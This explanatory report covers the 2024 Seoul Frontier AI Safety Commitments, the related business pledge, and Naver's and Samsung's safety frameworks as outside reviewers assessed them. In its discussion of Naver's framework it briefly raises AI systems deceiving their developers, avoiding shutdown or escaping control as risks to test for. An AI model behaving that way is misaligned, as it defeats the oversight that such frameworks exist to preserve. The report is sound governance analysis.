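# Naver and Samsung executives behind the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

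## May 2024: what was agreed in Seoul and who represented Naver and Samsung

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about how companies will handle severe risks from their most capable AI systems. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, after sixteen companies had agreed to them. Naver and Samsung Electronics were the two South Korean companies among them. The summit was the second in a series, after Britain's at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and before France's in Paris in February 2025.

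Naver operates South Korea's biggest internet portal, along with shopping, cloud and web-comic services. It also trains its own large language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write replies), of which HyperCLOVA X is the best known. At the Paris summit, Naver said its expertise came from combining its own AI technology with services that tens of millions of people use.

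Samsung Electronics makes phones, household appliances and semiconductors. It has a research arm, Samsung Research, and builds AI features into its devices and services. Other companies run their own AI services on its chips.

### The promises

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes" in the copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents. The companies are to manage the risks of their frontier AI, be accountable for doing so, and be suitably open about it with outsiders, including governments.

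Most of the substance falls under the first outcome. A company assesses a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It then sets thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless reduced. A threshold can be based on the model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or where the model will be used, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it. The company should also explain how it chose the threshold and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Next it describes how it will keep risks below the threshold and the procedure it will follow if a model reaches it. That procedure ends with the strongest promise in the document, which is that the company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no measure can keep the risk below the threshold.

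Under the second outcome, the companies promise to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to do all this. Under the third, they promise to report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or whose commercial sensitivity is out of proportion to the public benefit of releasing it, but they should still share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments (South Korea's, for Naver and Samsung). The companies must also explain what part, if any, outsiders play in judging their risks and their compliance.

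A preamble also lists existing good practices, including internal and external red teaming (testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm), protection of unreleased model weights against theft, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images.

Each company was to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess and limit severe risks by the time of the summit in France. The UK government's press release of 21 May, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, gives the same deadline for every company that had not already published one.

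The companies define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and state that every reference to AI in the commitments means frontier AI only. This gives a company whose models trail the leaders some room to argue that little of the text applies to it. A smaller developer, or one that mainly puts AI into phones, might make that argument, though OpenAI or Google could hardly do so. Still, the press release refers to frameworks from each company, with no exception for those behind the frontier.

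No inspector or penalty enforces the commitments, and a company that missed the Paris deadline would risk little beyond bad publicity. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, still said in the UK government release that he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. On that view, publication can partly substitute for enforcement, because outsiders can hold a company to what it has written. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added that a voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

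There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to open their systems to government testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had yet to give that access by late April 2024. Asked by Computer Weekly when it would push for mandatory commitments, the British technology department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

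### Who signed

Sixteen companies, from Amazon to Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text lists them as "the undersigned organisations" and does not name any person. The participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) also includes Naver and Samsung Electronics only as organisations. Korean press reports name the people who spoke at the summit but do not identify anyone as having signed for either firm. The evidence therefore does not support describing an executive of either company as a signatory.

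The British press release comes closest to linking individuals to the promises. It includes statements of support from named representatives of thirteen of the sixteen companies. Some are chief executives, such as Peng Zhang of Zhipu.ai, while others are lawyers or heads of policy. The statement for xAI is from Dan Hendrycks, an outside-facing safety adviser. Mistral AI, Naver and Samsung have no statements. A statement in a press release is weaker than a signature, but it identifies someone the public can later question about the company's endorsement. The closest equivalents for Naver and Samsung are two speeches from the same day.

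### The leaders' session of 21 May

The summit opened with an online session for heads of state and government, led by President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. Eleven private-sector participants took part, according to Daum's *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (2024), a Korea Herald story. The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* gives the full list, which includes Naver founder Lee Hae-jin, Samsung Electronics chairman Lee Jae-yong (also written Jay Y. Lee), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI.

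The Asia Business Daily also wrote that the companies attending the session joined the commitments. This is nearly right, but the participants and the signatories were not all the same. Eric Schmidt took part for his foundation, which is not among the sixteen signatories, and six companies that agreed to the commitments (Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) had nobody in the session. Taking part was therefore separate from signing, which is a further reason to treat the two Lees as speakers only.

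According to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme, the organisers would ask a limited number of participants to report on how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments, including how they ensured that models were safe, and how they supported innovation and inclusivity. Both Korean speakers focused more on innovation and inclusivity than on safety. Most of what the press printed of their speeches came from the companies.

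Lee Hae-jin was then Naver's Global Investment Officer. According to the account Naver published the next day, he said that a search engine returns many results for the user to choose from, whereas an AI system usually gives one answer immediately. He thought this would affect children and teenagers most, and so he considered it an AI safety issue. He then quoted the line from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* about control of the past and control of the future. He argued that if a handful of AI systems dominate the present, people will know history and culture only through the answers those systems give. He proposed having many models, each familiar with the culture and circumstances of its own region.

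He then said Naver would help other countries obtain "sovereign AI", meaning AI of their own that reflects their culture and values. It would also publish an AI Safety Framework in June, which would be more concrete than its existing ethics principles. This was the only promise in either speech that came with a date, and June was well before the Paris deadline.

The argument about diversity fits poorly with the commitments Naver joined on the same day, which concern severe risks from individual models. None of the eight paragraphs deals with how many models the world has or whose culture they reflect. The closest match is a line in the preamble about prioritizing research on societal risks. A country with ten models instead of two would still need to know whether any of them could help someone make a weapon. Naver also had a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it was offering its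 technology to countries that wanted their own models. These points don't refute the worry about single answers, but the speech gives little idea of how Naver would set a threshold.

Lee Jae-yong's remarks were closer to the language of the commitments. "Minimizing the misuse and maximizing the benefits of AI must be a global conversation", he told the session, in the English text that Samsung gave the press and Daum carries. The British press release also uses misuse as its example of a risk the frameworks should measure. Lee offered Samsung's cooperation on international standards.

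The rest of his speech was about access. The Asia Business Daily's *JY Attending AI Seoul Summit* gives the most detailed account. He said Samsung's low-power chips let other companies offer AI services more cheaply and with less energy, and that Samsung planned to put AI into its own products so that more people could use it. He also mentioned the company's support for engineers and its education programs for young people as ways to narrow technological gaps between and within countries. Reports of the speech don't mention a safety framework or a date for one, and Samsung's framework followed in February 2025.

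### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

On 22 May, the day after the leaders' session, fourteen companies announced a second document, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, at the AI Global Forum, a side event at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul. The similar names have caused some confusion, especially because English versions of Korean reports also call the commitments a "pledge". Lee Jong-ho, then South Korea's science minister, described the pledge as voluntary, according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*.

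The pledge is much broader than the commitments, and looser. Its text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), has one part for each of the summit's themes of safety, innovation and inclusivity:

- On safety, the companies promise internal policies for finding and managing risks, a response to AI safety incidents, cooperation with AI safety institutes, and work on methods such as watermarking that show users which content comes from AI.
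- On innovation, they promise continued investment in state-of-the-art models, joint projects with small firms and start-ups, and training for new specialists.
- On inclusivity, they promise services for socially vulnerable groups and help for developing countries that want to build and use AI.

The pledge lacks the features that give the commitments their force on paper. The companies do not promise to set thresholds, publish a safety framework or stop work on a model. The pledge often qualifies its safety provisions with "where appropriate". Under its second theme, the companies even commit to keep investing in advanced AI.

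Eight companies joined both documents: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung Electronics. The other six in the pledge were Adobe, Salesforce and four Korean firms: the internet company Kakao, the telecoms operators KT and SK Telecom, and LG AI Research, the LG group's AI laboratory. A fifteenth company, Cisco Systems, joined in August 2024. The pledge lists the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside the G7's code of conduct and a United Nations resolution, and its companies say they will work "in line with these initiatives", which is a much weaker promise than agreeing to the commitments. Of the six Korean companies in the pledge, only Naver and Samsung had also promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit.

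It is unclear who represented Naver and Samsung at the forum. The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'* reports that the minister announced the pledge with company representatives, including Naver's and Samsung's, but names none of them. The newspaper's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT*, which covers the ministers' session at the same institute that day, lists Samsung among the companies but not Naver. Its *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted* counts 22 participants from companies, universities and civil society but does not name who came from Samsung.

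No report of 22 May places Ha Jung-woo or Cheun Kyung-whoon on the stage, though they are the natural guesses for Naver and Samsung. Ha, the head of Naver's AI centre, and Cheun, the president of Samsung Research, were the firms' invitees to Bletchley in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung, Naver, gov't to attend AI safety summit in Britain* (2023). Ha was still at Naver in April 2024, when the slides of his talk, *초거대AI가 불러온 대변화와 우리의 대응전략* (2024), listed him as head of its Future AI Center and of AI innovation at its cloud subsidiary. Bae Kyung-hoon, then head of LG AI Research, was at the institute on the afternoon of 22 May to conclude an agreement with UNESCO on an AI ethics course, according to LG (2024), but that does not establish who spoke for LG when the minister announced the pledge.

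### Where the executives are now

Lee Hae-jin gave up the post of Global Investment Officer in March 2025 to chair Naver's board. After the shareholders' meeting, he returned to the theme of his Seoul speech, telling reporters that it was "very sad" for the world to use only one or two AIs. *Chairman Lee Hae-jin*, the Asia Business Daily report that quotes him, also covers Choi Soo-yeon's reappointment as chief executive. Choi had represented Naver at the Paris summit a month earlier, so the company sent a different person to each of the three summits: Ha, Lee Hae-jin, then Choi.

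Lee Jae-yong remains chairman of Samsung Electronics. *President Lee unveils 'San Francisco AI Declaration' in the U.S* (Choi, 2026) reports that he and Lee Hae-jin, each with the title of chairman, attended the South Korean president's AI summit in San Francisco on 24 July 2026. Cheun was still Samsung's president and chief technical officer in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung, Naver executives to attend AI Action Summit in Paris next week* (2025), but he may have moved since.

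Ha led the development of HyperCLOVA and HyperCLOVA X at Naver, then joined the government in June 2025 as the first senior presidential secretary for AI under President Lee Jae-myung. On 30 August 2026, the president chose him as full-time vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, which draws up the country's AI plans, according to *하정우, 국가AI전략위 상근부위원장으로…"산적한 AI 현안 단계적 해결"* (김, 2026). He held that post on 12 November 2026, when the Korean business daily 이데일리 (2026) photographed him at its AI forum.

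Bae has made a similar move. He is now deputy prime minister and heads the science ministry (장, 2026, *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*), which announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge. Under the commitments, companies are expected to take advice on their thresholds from their home governments. In South Korea, the government's senior AI officials now include a former head of AI at Naver and a former head of AI research at LG.

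## June 2024: Naver's first AI Safety Framework

Naver published its AI Safety Framework (ASF) on 17 June 2024, just under four weeks after the Seoul summit and almost eight months before the Paris deadline. Lee Hae-jin had told the leaders' session to expect it in June. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* called it the first attempt of its kind in South Korea. In July 2026, Naver issued a revised version, ASF 2.0, in which it refers to the 2024 framework as "ASF Beta".

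According to Naver's press release, the framework follows the company's 2021 AI ethics principles and CHEC, an internal ethics consultation process set up in 2022. Chief executive Choi Soo-yeon said Naver created the framework because building HyperCLOVA X had shown that culture, geopolitics and local understanding affect the safety of AI as well as its performance, and because the company was taking its "sovereign AI" abroad. Choi promised to keep improving the framework during that expansion. Neither the release nor the framework mentions the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

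Naver has since reissued the framework as a PDF. The cover of the English version has the original date but no revision date. It names the Naver AI Safety Center as the document's manager, although the governance section still lists a body called the Future AI Center. The rules are the same as in the English web text that Naver (2024) posted on 7 August 2024. The PDF adds a footnote about computing power and a closing section on future plans, but those plans may not be new, since the June press release already described some of them. The Korean PDF differs in meaning from the English one in a few places.

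### The scale for loss-of-control risk

The framework covers two risks. In the English text, loss-of-control risk means AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", which excludes today's automation. Misuse risk means people using an AI system to develop biochemical weapons or in other ways that go against its purpose. Naver has a "risk assessment scale" for loss of control and a "risk assessment matrix" for misuse.

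The scale first sorts AI systems by technological level into hyperscale, frontier and future AI. Frontier AI means the most capable systems that exist now or will exist in the next few years, and it is the only type with an evaluation timetable. The English web text gives the evaluation cycle for hyperscale AI as "non-existent". Naver will decide how often to evaluate future AI once it knows what those systems can do.

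The framework does not name any model to which its scale applies, so it is unclear whether Naver's main model, HyperCLOVA X, counts as a frontier model, which would need regular evaluation, or only as a hyperscale one, which would need none. In a post of 19 August 2024, Naver called it a frontier model and, in the same sentence, the world's third hyper-scale generative model. The post suggests that HyperCLOVA X belongs in the frontier category.

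Naver aims to evaluate a frontier system every three months, or sooner if its performance has risen sixfold. Since larger systems usually perform better, the company says the amount of computing can indicate capability. According to a footnote in the PDF, this means the computing used to train the system.

As an illustration, suppose that Naver evaluates a model on 1 March and finishes training its successor on 1 April:

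- If the successor took five times as much compute to train, it falls short of the trigger. Naver can wait for the next regular evaluation on 1 June.
- If it took six times as much, Naver should evaluate it in April. (The press release says "more than six times", in which case a model at exactly six times could also wait until June.)

The scale ties evaluations to the calendar and to performance, but not to release. Naver could therefore follow it and still release the fivefold model in mid-April, six weeks before evaluating the model for loss of control. Under the commitments, companies assess a model's risks before they release it.

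The advantage of training compute as a measure is that Naver can count it, whereas a sixfold rise in "performance" has no clear meaning on its own. For example, a model that gets 20% of the questions right on a test cannot improve sixfold, because that would be 120%. But compute doesn't measure improvements from other sources, such as better training data or giving a model more time to work on each question. Naver does not explain why it chose a factor of six.

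Only the Korean text says that loss-of-control risk does not rise continuously as performance improves, although some people think it could arise once systems become advanced enough. If that is right, a dangerous change might come with a much smaller improvement than sixfold, and the three-month cycle would then be the more useful half of the rule.

The larger problem is that Naver does not say what an evaluation consists of. It doesn't name any tests, say what result would count as a failure, or say what it would do after one. An engineer following the framework would know when to evaluate a model, but not whether to look for deception, attempts to avoid being shut down, or something else. The August post adds to the uncertainty because it describes loss of control as people giving AI too much power or leaving decisions to it entirely. That is a real concern, but testing for it would mean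 studying users as well as the model.

### The matrix for misuse risk

The matrix gives Naver's staff more to work with. They first ask whether a system is for general use or for a special field, and whether it could cause harm in that field. Different departments then work together to judge the system's risks over its whole lifecycle and how much it needs guardrails. These can be technical, such as safety updates to HyperCLOVA X, or matters of policy. The two answers put the system in one of four cells:

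| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| **General purpose** | Low risk: deploy the system and monitor it afterwards | Risk identified: withhold the system until Naver has taken additional safety measures |
| **Special purpose** | Risk identified: open the system only to authorised users | High risk: do not deploy the system |

The English text gives "biochemical weaponization" as its example of a special use. Taken literally, this means Naver would offer authorised users a weapons system if it needed few guardrails. The Korean text has "biochemical substance development" and the English press release has "biochemical material development", so "weaponization" is almost certainly a mistranslation.

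If Naver built a model to help drug researchers, it would belong in the bottom row because biochemistry is a special field. If the model only predicted the solubility of known compounds in water, staff would probably judge the need for guardrails to be low, and Naver would offer it only to qualified users, perhaps employees of registered laboratories. If the model could also design new toxins, the need would be high and Naver should not deploy it.

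A general chatbot might pick up the same knowledge of toxins from its training data. It would go in the top right cell, and Naver could release it after adding guardrails that block this ability in ordinary use. The difference in treatment makes some sense because a chatbot is still useful without its knowledge of toxins, whereas blocking a specialist model's main ability may leave little worth releasing.

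Deciding what counts as a high need is difficult. In the English text, departments "calculate the probability of risks", but there is no threshold for when a probability is too high. The Korean text is weaker, since it only has them assess whether a risk could occur. Two teams could reasonably put the same biochemistry model in different cells, and an outsider couldn't tell which team was right.

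Naver is also ambiguous about its one outright ban. In the framework, it writes that a special-purpose system with a high need for guardrails may exist "in theory", and that Naver should not deploy it. According to the press release, Naver withholds any system that needs extensive safety measures, whatever its intended use, until it has adequately reduced the risks. Under that version, Naver would delay deploying the model that designs toxins instead of banning it.

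### Who makes the decisions

The framework sets out three levels of governance. The Future AI Center, which Naver opened in January 2024, brings together different teams to discuss risks at the working level. A risk management working group then decides which of these to raise with the board. The board, or its risk management committee, makes the final decision.

Under this arrangement, directors, rather than the people who build or sell the product, make the final decision. But the board relies on the working group to report problems, and the framework has no rule about what the group must report, even for models in the "do not deploy" cell. It also sets no deadline for a decision. The commitments call for roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, but Naver's text covers only the roles and doesn't mention staff or budgets.

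### How the framework compares with the commitments

Thresholds are central to the commitments, but the framework has none for loss of control. A sixfold rise in performance triggers a review of the model, but it isn't a level of risk that Naver considers intolerable. For misuse, a "high need for guardrails" works as a rough threshold, but it falls short of what the companies agreed in Seoul because nobody outside Naver could tell whether a model had crossed it.

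The framework is also weaker than the Seoul commitments on when to stop work on a model. In Seoul, Naver promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. The framework's "do not deploy" cell covers only deployment, so Naver could go on training the toxin model and using it in-house. The model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would also remain on Naver's servers, and the framework has no measures to protect them from theft. The framework has no stopping rule for loss of control, where a halt to development arguably matters most, since a system that escapes its developers' control could do harm before its release.

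Naver published the framework but does not promise to publish the results of its evaluations or let outsiders help check them. It does have research partnerships with Seoul National University and the science university KAIST. In April 2024 it also held a red teaming challenge in which members of the public tried to provoke language models into seven kinds of bad output, including disinformation, discrimination and help with cyberattacks. Exercises like this can find real faults, but apart from the cyberattacks, they have little to do with the severe risks in the commitments.

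In Naver's favor, it published well ahead of the deadline, when there were few such documents to learn from, and presented the text as something it would keep updating. In the closing part of the PDF, Naver says, without giving dates, that it will make the framework more concrete, build it into the CHEC ethics process and work with AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

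Naver's best argument is about language and culture. With universities and other partners, it built Korean datasets for training and testing models, and it adapted benchmarks that reflected British and American culture. It used the results on HyperCLOVA X and released part of the data publicly. A developer that tests mainly in English could miss problems that appear in Korean, and Naver is well placed to find them. But the work it describes is mostly about bias and sensitive social questions. The same reasoning would support checking whether a model refuses to help with a weapon as reliably in Korean as in English. The framework includes no such check, although one would have applied Naver's expertise in Korean language and culture to the risks it had promised to manage.

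### Outside assessments

The most detailed outside assessment comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, a demanding standard for a young industry. The study appeared in December 2025 and was revised in March 2026, so it covers Naver's 2024 framework and not ASF 2.0. Naver scored 10% overall, ahead of only Cohere at 8%.

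| Part of the assessment | Naver | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 7% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 8% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 17% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| **Total** | **10%** | **18%** | **34% (Anthropic)** |

Stelling and colleagues gave Naver some credit on risk identification for covering loss of control and biochemical weapons. They marked it down for leaving out nuclear and radiological risks, manipulation and automated AI research without saying why. They also found no process for discovering new kinds of risk and no step-by-step account of how an AI system might lead to a disaster.

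Naver scored low on analysis because its framework lacks thresholds. The study found no indicators for loss of control and only a vague one for misuse. Naver received 10% on the criterion for pausing development, because it promises to delay deployment but does not say what would make it pause development. On treatment, it scored zero for containment, the security measures that keep a model from being stolen or escaping. It also scored zero for sharing evaluation results.

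Naver scored 90% on two criteria, the frequency of its evaluations, where only Anthropic did better, and the board's role in decisions, where it tied with OpenAI. Under the study's weights, these two marks account for about a third of Naver's total score. The board mark alone accounts for more than half of its governance score.

Both marks are for what Naver wrote down. Stelling and colleagues say they assess whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. A framework can therefore score 90% for a strict timetable even if the test is undefined. The method can also mark Naver too low, because it ignores anything outside the framework. Naver earned nothing for the regular red teaming of HyperCLOVA X in 14 areas that it described in its August post. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write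 its framework, which came third. This has no bearing on Naver's marks.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, treats Naver's document as a full member of the same group. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts it among twelve published frontier AI safety policies and checks each of them for nine elements. METR found five in Naver's:

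- safeguards on deployed models
- conditions for halting deployment
- a timetable for evaluations
- accountability
- a plan for updates

The four elements that METR did not find are capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting development, and evaluations designed to bring out everything a model can do. This comparison counts what each policy contains, not how good it is. METR says in *Published company policies*, its index of such documents, that including a policy is not an endorsement of its substance. Even by this simpler measure, only Cohere has fewer of the nine elements than Naver, which has the same number as the chipmaker NVIDIA. Naver's is also the only one of the twelve companies' policies with nothing on securing model weights.

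## February 2025: Samsung's framework, the later signatories and the absence of Japanese developers

The companies had until the AI Action Summit in Paris to publish their safety frameworks. The summit opened on 10 February 2025, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecoms agency ITU, treats that day as the deadline. Naver had already published its framework. Samsung Electronics announced its own that month, and its technology chief, Cheun Kyung-whoon, was due to attend the summit, according to the news agency IANS (2025). Samsung's framework has no date, so it is unclear whether the company released it before the opening day.

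The Seoul commitments required companies to do more than publish something. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported on 19 February that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had fallen short on at least part of the commitments, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

### Samsung's framework for on-device AI

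Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and covers on-device AI, which runs on a phone or appliance instead of in a data centre. Samsung's stated concerns are users' privacy, the reliability of its systems and malicious attacks. The framework has two processes and four "components" that support them.

One process, data and model governance, starts with the data that goes into a model. Staff plan what data they need and assess its quality and risks. They monitor how the company acquires it, verify it, keep records and register it. They track it with a "data card", a short standard record. Staff also keep cards for models, work through a checklist of safety principles, and assess fairness, transparency and accountability. If Samsung later learned that a data set contained private photographs, for example, records like these would help it find the affected models.

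The other process is safety evaluation and red teaming. Samsung runs each model through public benchmarks that measure toxicity, bias, truthfulness and overall reliability, and a red team attacks its models under controlled conditions. The work has four phases:

1. Planning: reviewers and developers work out which threats a model faces, then set the goals, scope and resources of the tests.
2. Analysis and design: staff assess the model's risks, choose benchmarks and reference models to compare it with, and design hostile tests.
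3. Evaluation and testing: staff compare the model with the reference models and attack it, both by hand and automatically, in an environment isolated from the live system. They send interim reports to the developers.
4. Operation and maintenance: after the final reports, developers choose a remedy, such as retraining the model or deploying a safer one, and the evaluators test again.

The four components are "model and system", "data platform", "tools" and "AI governance". Samsung describes each in only a sentence or two, mostly restating what the processes need, such as periodic evaluation throughout a model's life, secure handling of data, software for monitoring, and internal policies. An AI Strategy Team runs the framework with other departments and updates the processes as laws change.

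Samsung's *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles* page describes the company's hierarchy in more detail. The AI Strategy Team, Samsung Research, the compliance team and other departments sit on an AI Governance Council, which reports important issues to an AI Strategy Committee under the chief executive. At Naver, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision, whereas Samsung's structure is headed by the chief executive, who also runs the business that would sell the product.

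### How it compares with the commitments

The framework does not name any severe risks, such as weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control. The benchmarks measure everyday faults such as toxic language, not dangerous knowledge, so a model could do well on them and still help someone produce a pathogen.

Red teaming could find more, but Samsung presents it mainly as a defence against attacks on its own models, which is a different problem from misuse. Someone who tricks a phone's assistant into revealing private messages harms the phone's owner, whereas someone who asks it how to make a poison may harm strangers without attacking the assistant. Lee Jae-yong had spoken in Seoul about minimizing misuse, but the word does not appear in the framework. Samsung's ethics page comes closer. It lists "misuse of generated results" and "dangerous information" among the risks Samsung tests for,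 though Samsung doesn't explain what information counts as dangerous.

The framework also sets no threshold. Suppose Samsung tests a new writing assistant and gets toxic replies to 3% of prompts, compared with 5% for the reference model. Staff would know the new model is better on this measure, but the framework gives them no way to decide whether 3% is acceptable. A bad model could also look good if the reference model were poor.

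The closest thing to a condition for stopping is the option of deploying a safer model. Samsung does not say what happens if no safer model exists or what test result would force the developers to use the option, and it does not promise to halt development. It does somewhat better on roles and resources, since it names a responsible team and includes resources in the planning phase, but it gives outsiders no part in judging the results.

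METR counts Naver's 2024 framework among twelve frontier safety policies, but not Samsung's. Its undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers all twenty companies that had joined the commitments by February 2025. Twelve had published a policy, six had published no framework, and METR describes the other two, IBM and Samsung, separately. According to METR, IBM summarized its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, while Samsung "has published an on-device AI Safety Framework". METR's March 2025 report mentions the two companies only in a footnote, as having published "similar documents" in response to the commitments. A later edition still counts twelve policies.

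METR doesn't explain why it separates Samsung, but its list of nine common elements suggests a reason. Samsung's text matches three of them at best, and each only in part:

- Samsung evaluates models periodically, but gives no interval.
- It makes a team accountable, but provides for no outside oversight.
- It updates its processes, but only mentions doing so in response to laws and regulations.

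It has nothing on capability thresholds or on protecting model weights from theft.

### Which promise was Samsung keeping?

METR describes the framework as a response to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but Samsung links it to the Seoul AI Business Pledge. On its ethics page, last updated on 26 June 2026, Samsung writes that it joined the pledge in May 2024 and fulfilled its commitments under it in February 2025, including by announcing the framework. The page covers Samsung's part in the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits but does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

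This is odd because the pledge did not ask any company to publish a safety framework. The commitments set that requirement and the Paris deadline. Samsung may have confused two documents with similar names, or it may prefer to be judged by the less demanding one, but there is no good evidence for either explanation.

The assessment of Samsung's framework depends heavily on which document it is judged against. The pledge calls for internal policies to find and manage risks, and the framework is a reasonable description of such policies. But it lacks the central parts of what the commitments require. Someone who relied on the ethics page would not learn that Samsung had promised anything about thresholds or stopping.

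Samsung does not claim, in the framework or on the ethics page, that it has no frontier AI and therefore nothing to set thresholds for. It could argue this, since a model small enough to run on a phone is very unlikely to match the most advanced ones, but its disclosures about its models don't settle the matter. In a summary of its training data dated 1 January 2026, Samsung (2026) confirms that it trains its own generative AI on public, licensed and synthetic data. The summary leaves out other companies' systems and gives no model sizes or amounts of computing power.

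Even if Samsung is well behind the frontier, it could have addressed severe risks. METR has written a sample "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI" for developers in roughly this position. In perhaps one page, Samsung could have stated that none of its models was close to the frontier, named the capability or amount of training compute at which it would start testing for severe risks, and promised to check regularly. The framework is also restricted to on-device AI, so it would not cover a larger model that Samsung ran on servers.

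NVIDIA is also mainly a hardware company, yet its Frontier AI Risk Assessment covers cyberattacks, manipulation, discrimination at scale, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to METR.

There is no sign that Samsung has revised its framework. In June 2026, its ethics page still listed the document and mentioned only the 2025 announcement.

### The four later signatories

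Four companies joined the commitments after Seoul: NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. The UK government added them to its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. Magic is a Californian company that works on automating research and programming, and MiniMax and 01.AI are Chinese developers. Zhipu.ai had previously been the only Chinese company on the list (MLex, 2025). Magic and NVIDIA have published frameworks, while METR's index lists MiniMax and 01.AI among the companies that had not.

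The UK government's page for the commitments shows no update after 7 February 2025. The official list therefore still has twenty companies in December 2026, none Japanese. The Seoul AI Business Pledge, which Cisco joined later, has no Japanese company either.

Japan's government did take part in the Seoul summit, joining nine other countries and the European Union in the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). In it, the leaders only "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, one of the weakest forms of acknowledgment in diplomatic language. In the same paragraph, they say they will continue to support the code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in 2023 under Japan's presidency.

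Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, featured the Hiroshima process prominently in his video message to the leaders' session. He called it and the Seoul summit's initiatives complementary, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Prime Minister Kishida’s Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders’ Session* (2024). He also mentioned Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, and its guidelines for businesses, which followed in April.

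Neither the declaration nor the official summary of Kishida's message explains why no Japanese companies joined the Seoul commitments. Companies could back the Hiroshima reporting system and also join the commitments. MLex names OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google as having done both.

### Japanese developers in the Hiroshima process

The Hiroshima reporting system opened on the day the UK government extended its list. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they manage AI, and the OECD publishes the answers. *Launch of the “Reporting Framework” for the International Code of Conduct* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists seven Japanese AI developers that intended to take part. All seven had reported by the end of April 2025, and four more Japanese organisations reported later. The table shows the publication dates in the OECD's list of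 reports, which runs to 19 November 2026.

| Japanese organisation | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| NTT | 11 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 |
| Preferred Networks | 11 April 2025 | None |
| NEC | 15 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 |
| SoftBank | 16 April 2025 | None |
| KDDI | 18 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 |
| Fujitsu | 22 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 |
| Rakuten | 23 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 |
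| Hitachi | 13 November 2025 | 2 October 2026 |
| ABEJA | 18 November 2025 | None |
| Ubie | 2 October 2026 | None |
| Cognisant | 10 November 2026 | None |

According to OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations, including Preferred Networks, SoftBank and ABEJA, pledged in May 2026 to report under a new version of the questionnaire. None of these three had a second report on the list by 19 November.

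Naver and Samsung are not on the list, although companies outside the G7 can report. The only South Korean entries are from a company, By My Side Labs, and from Fayston Preparatory School, which has reported twice.

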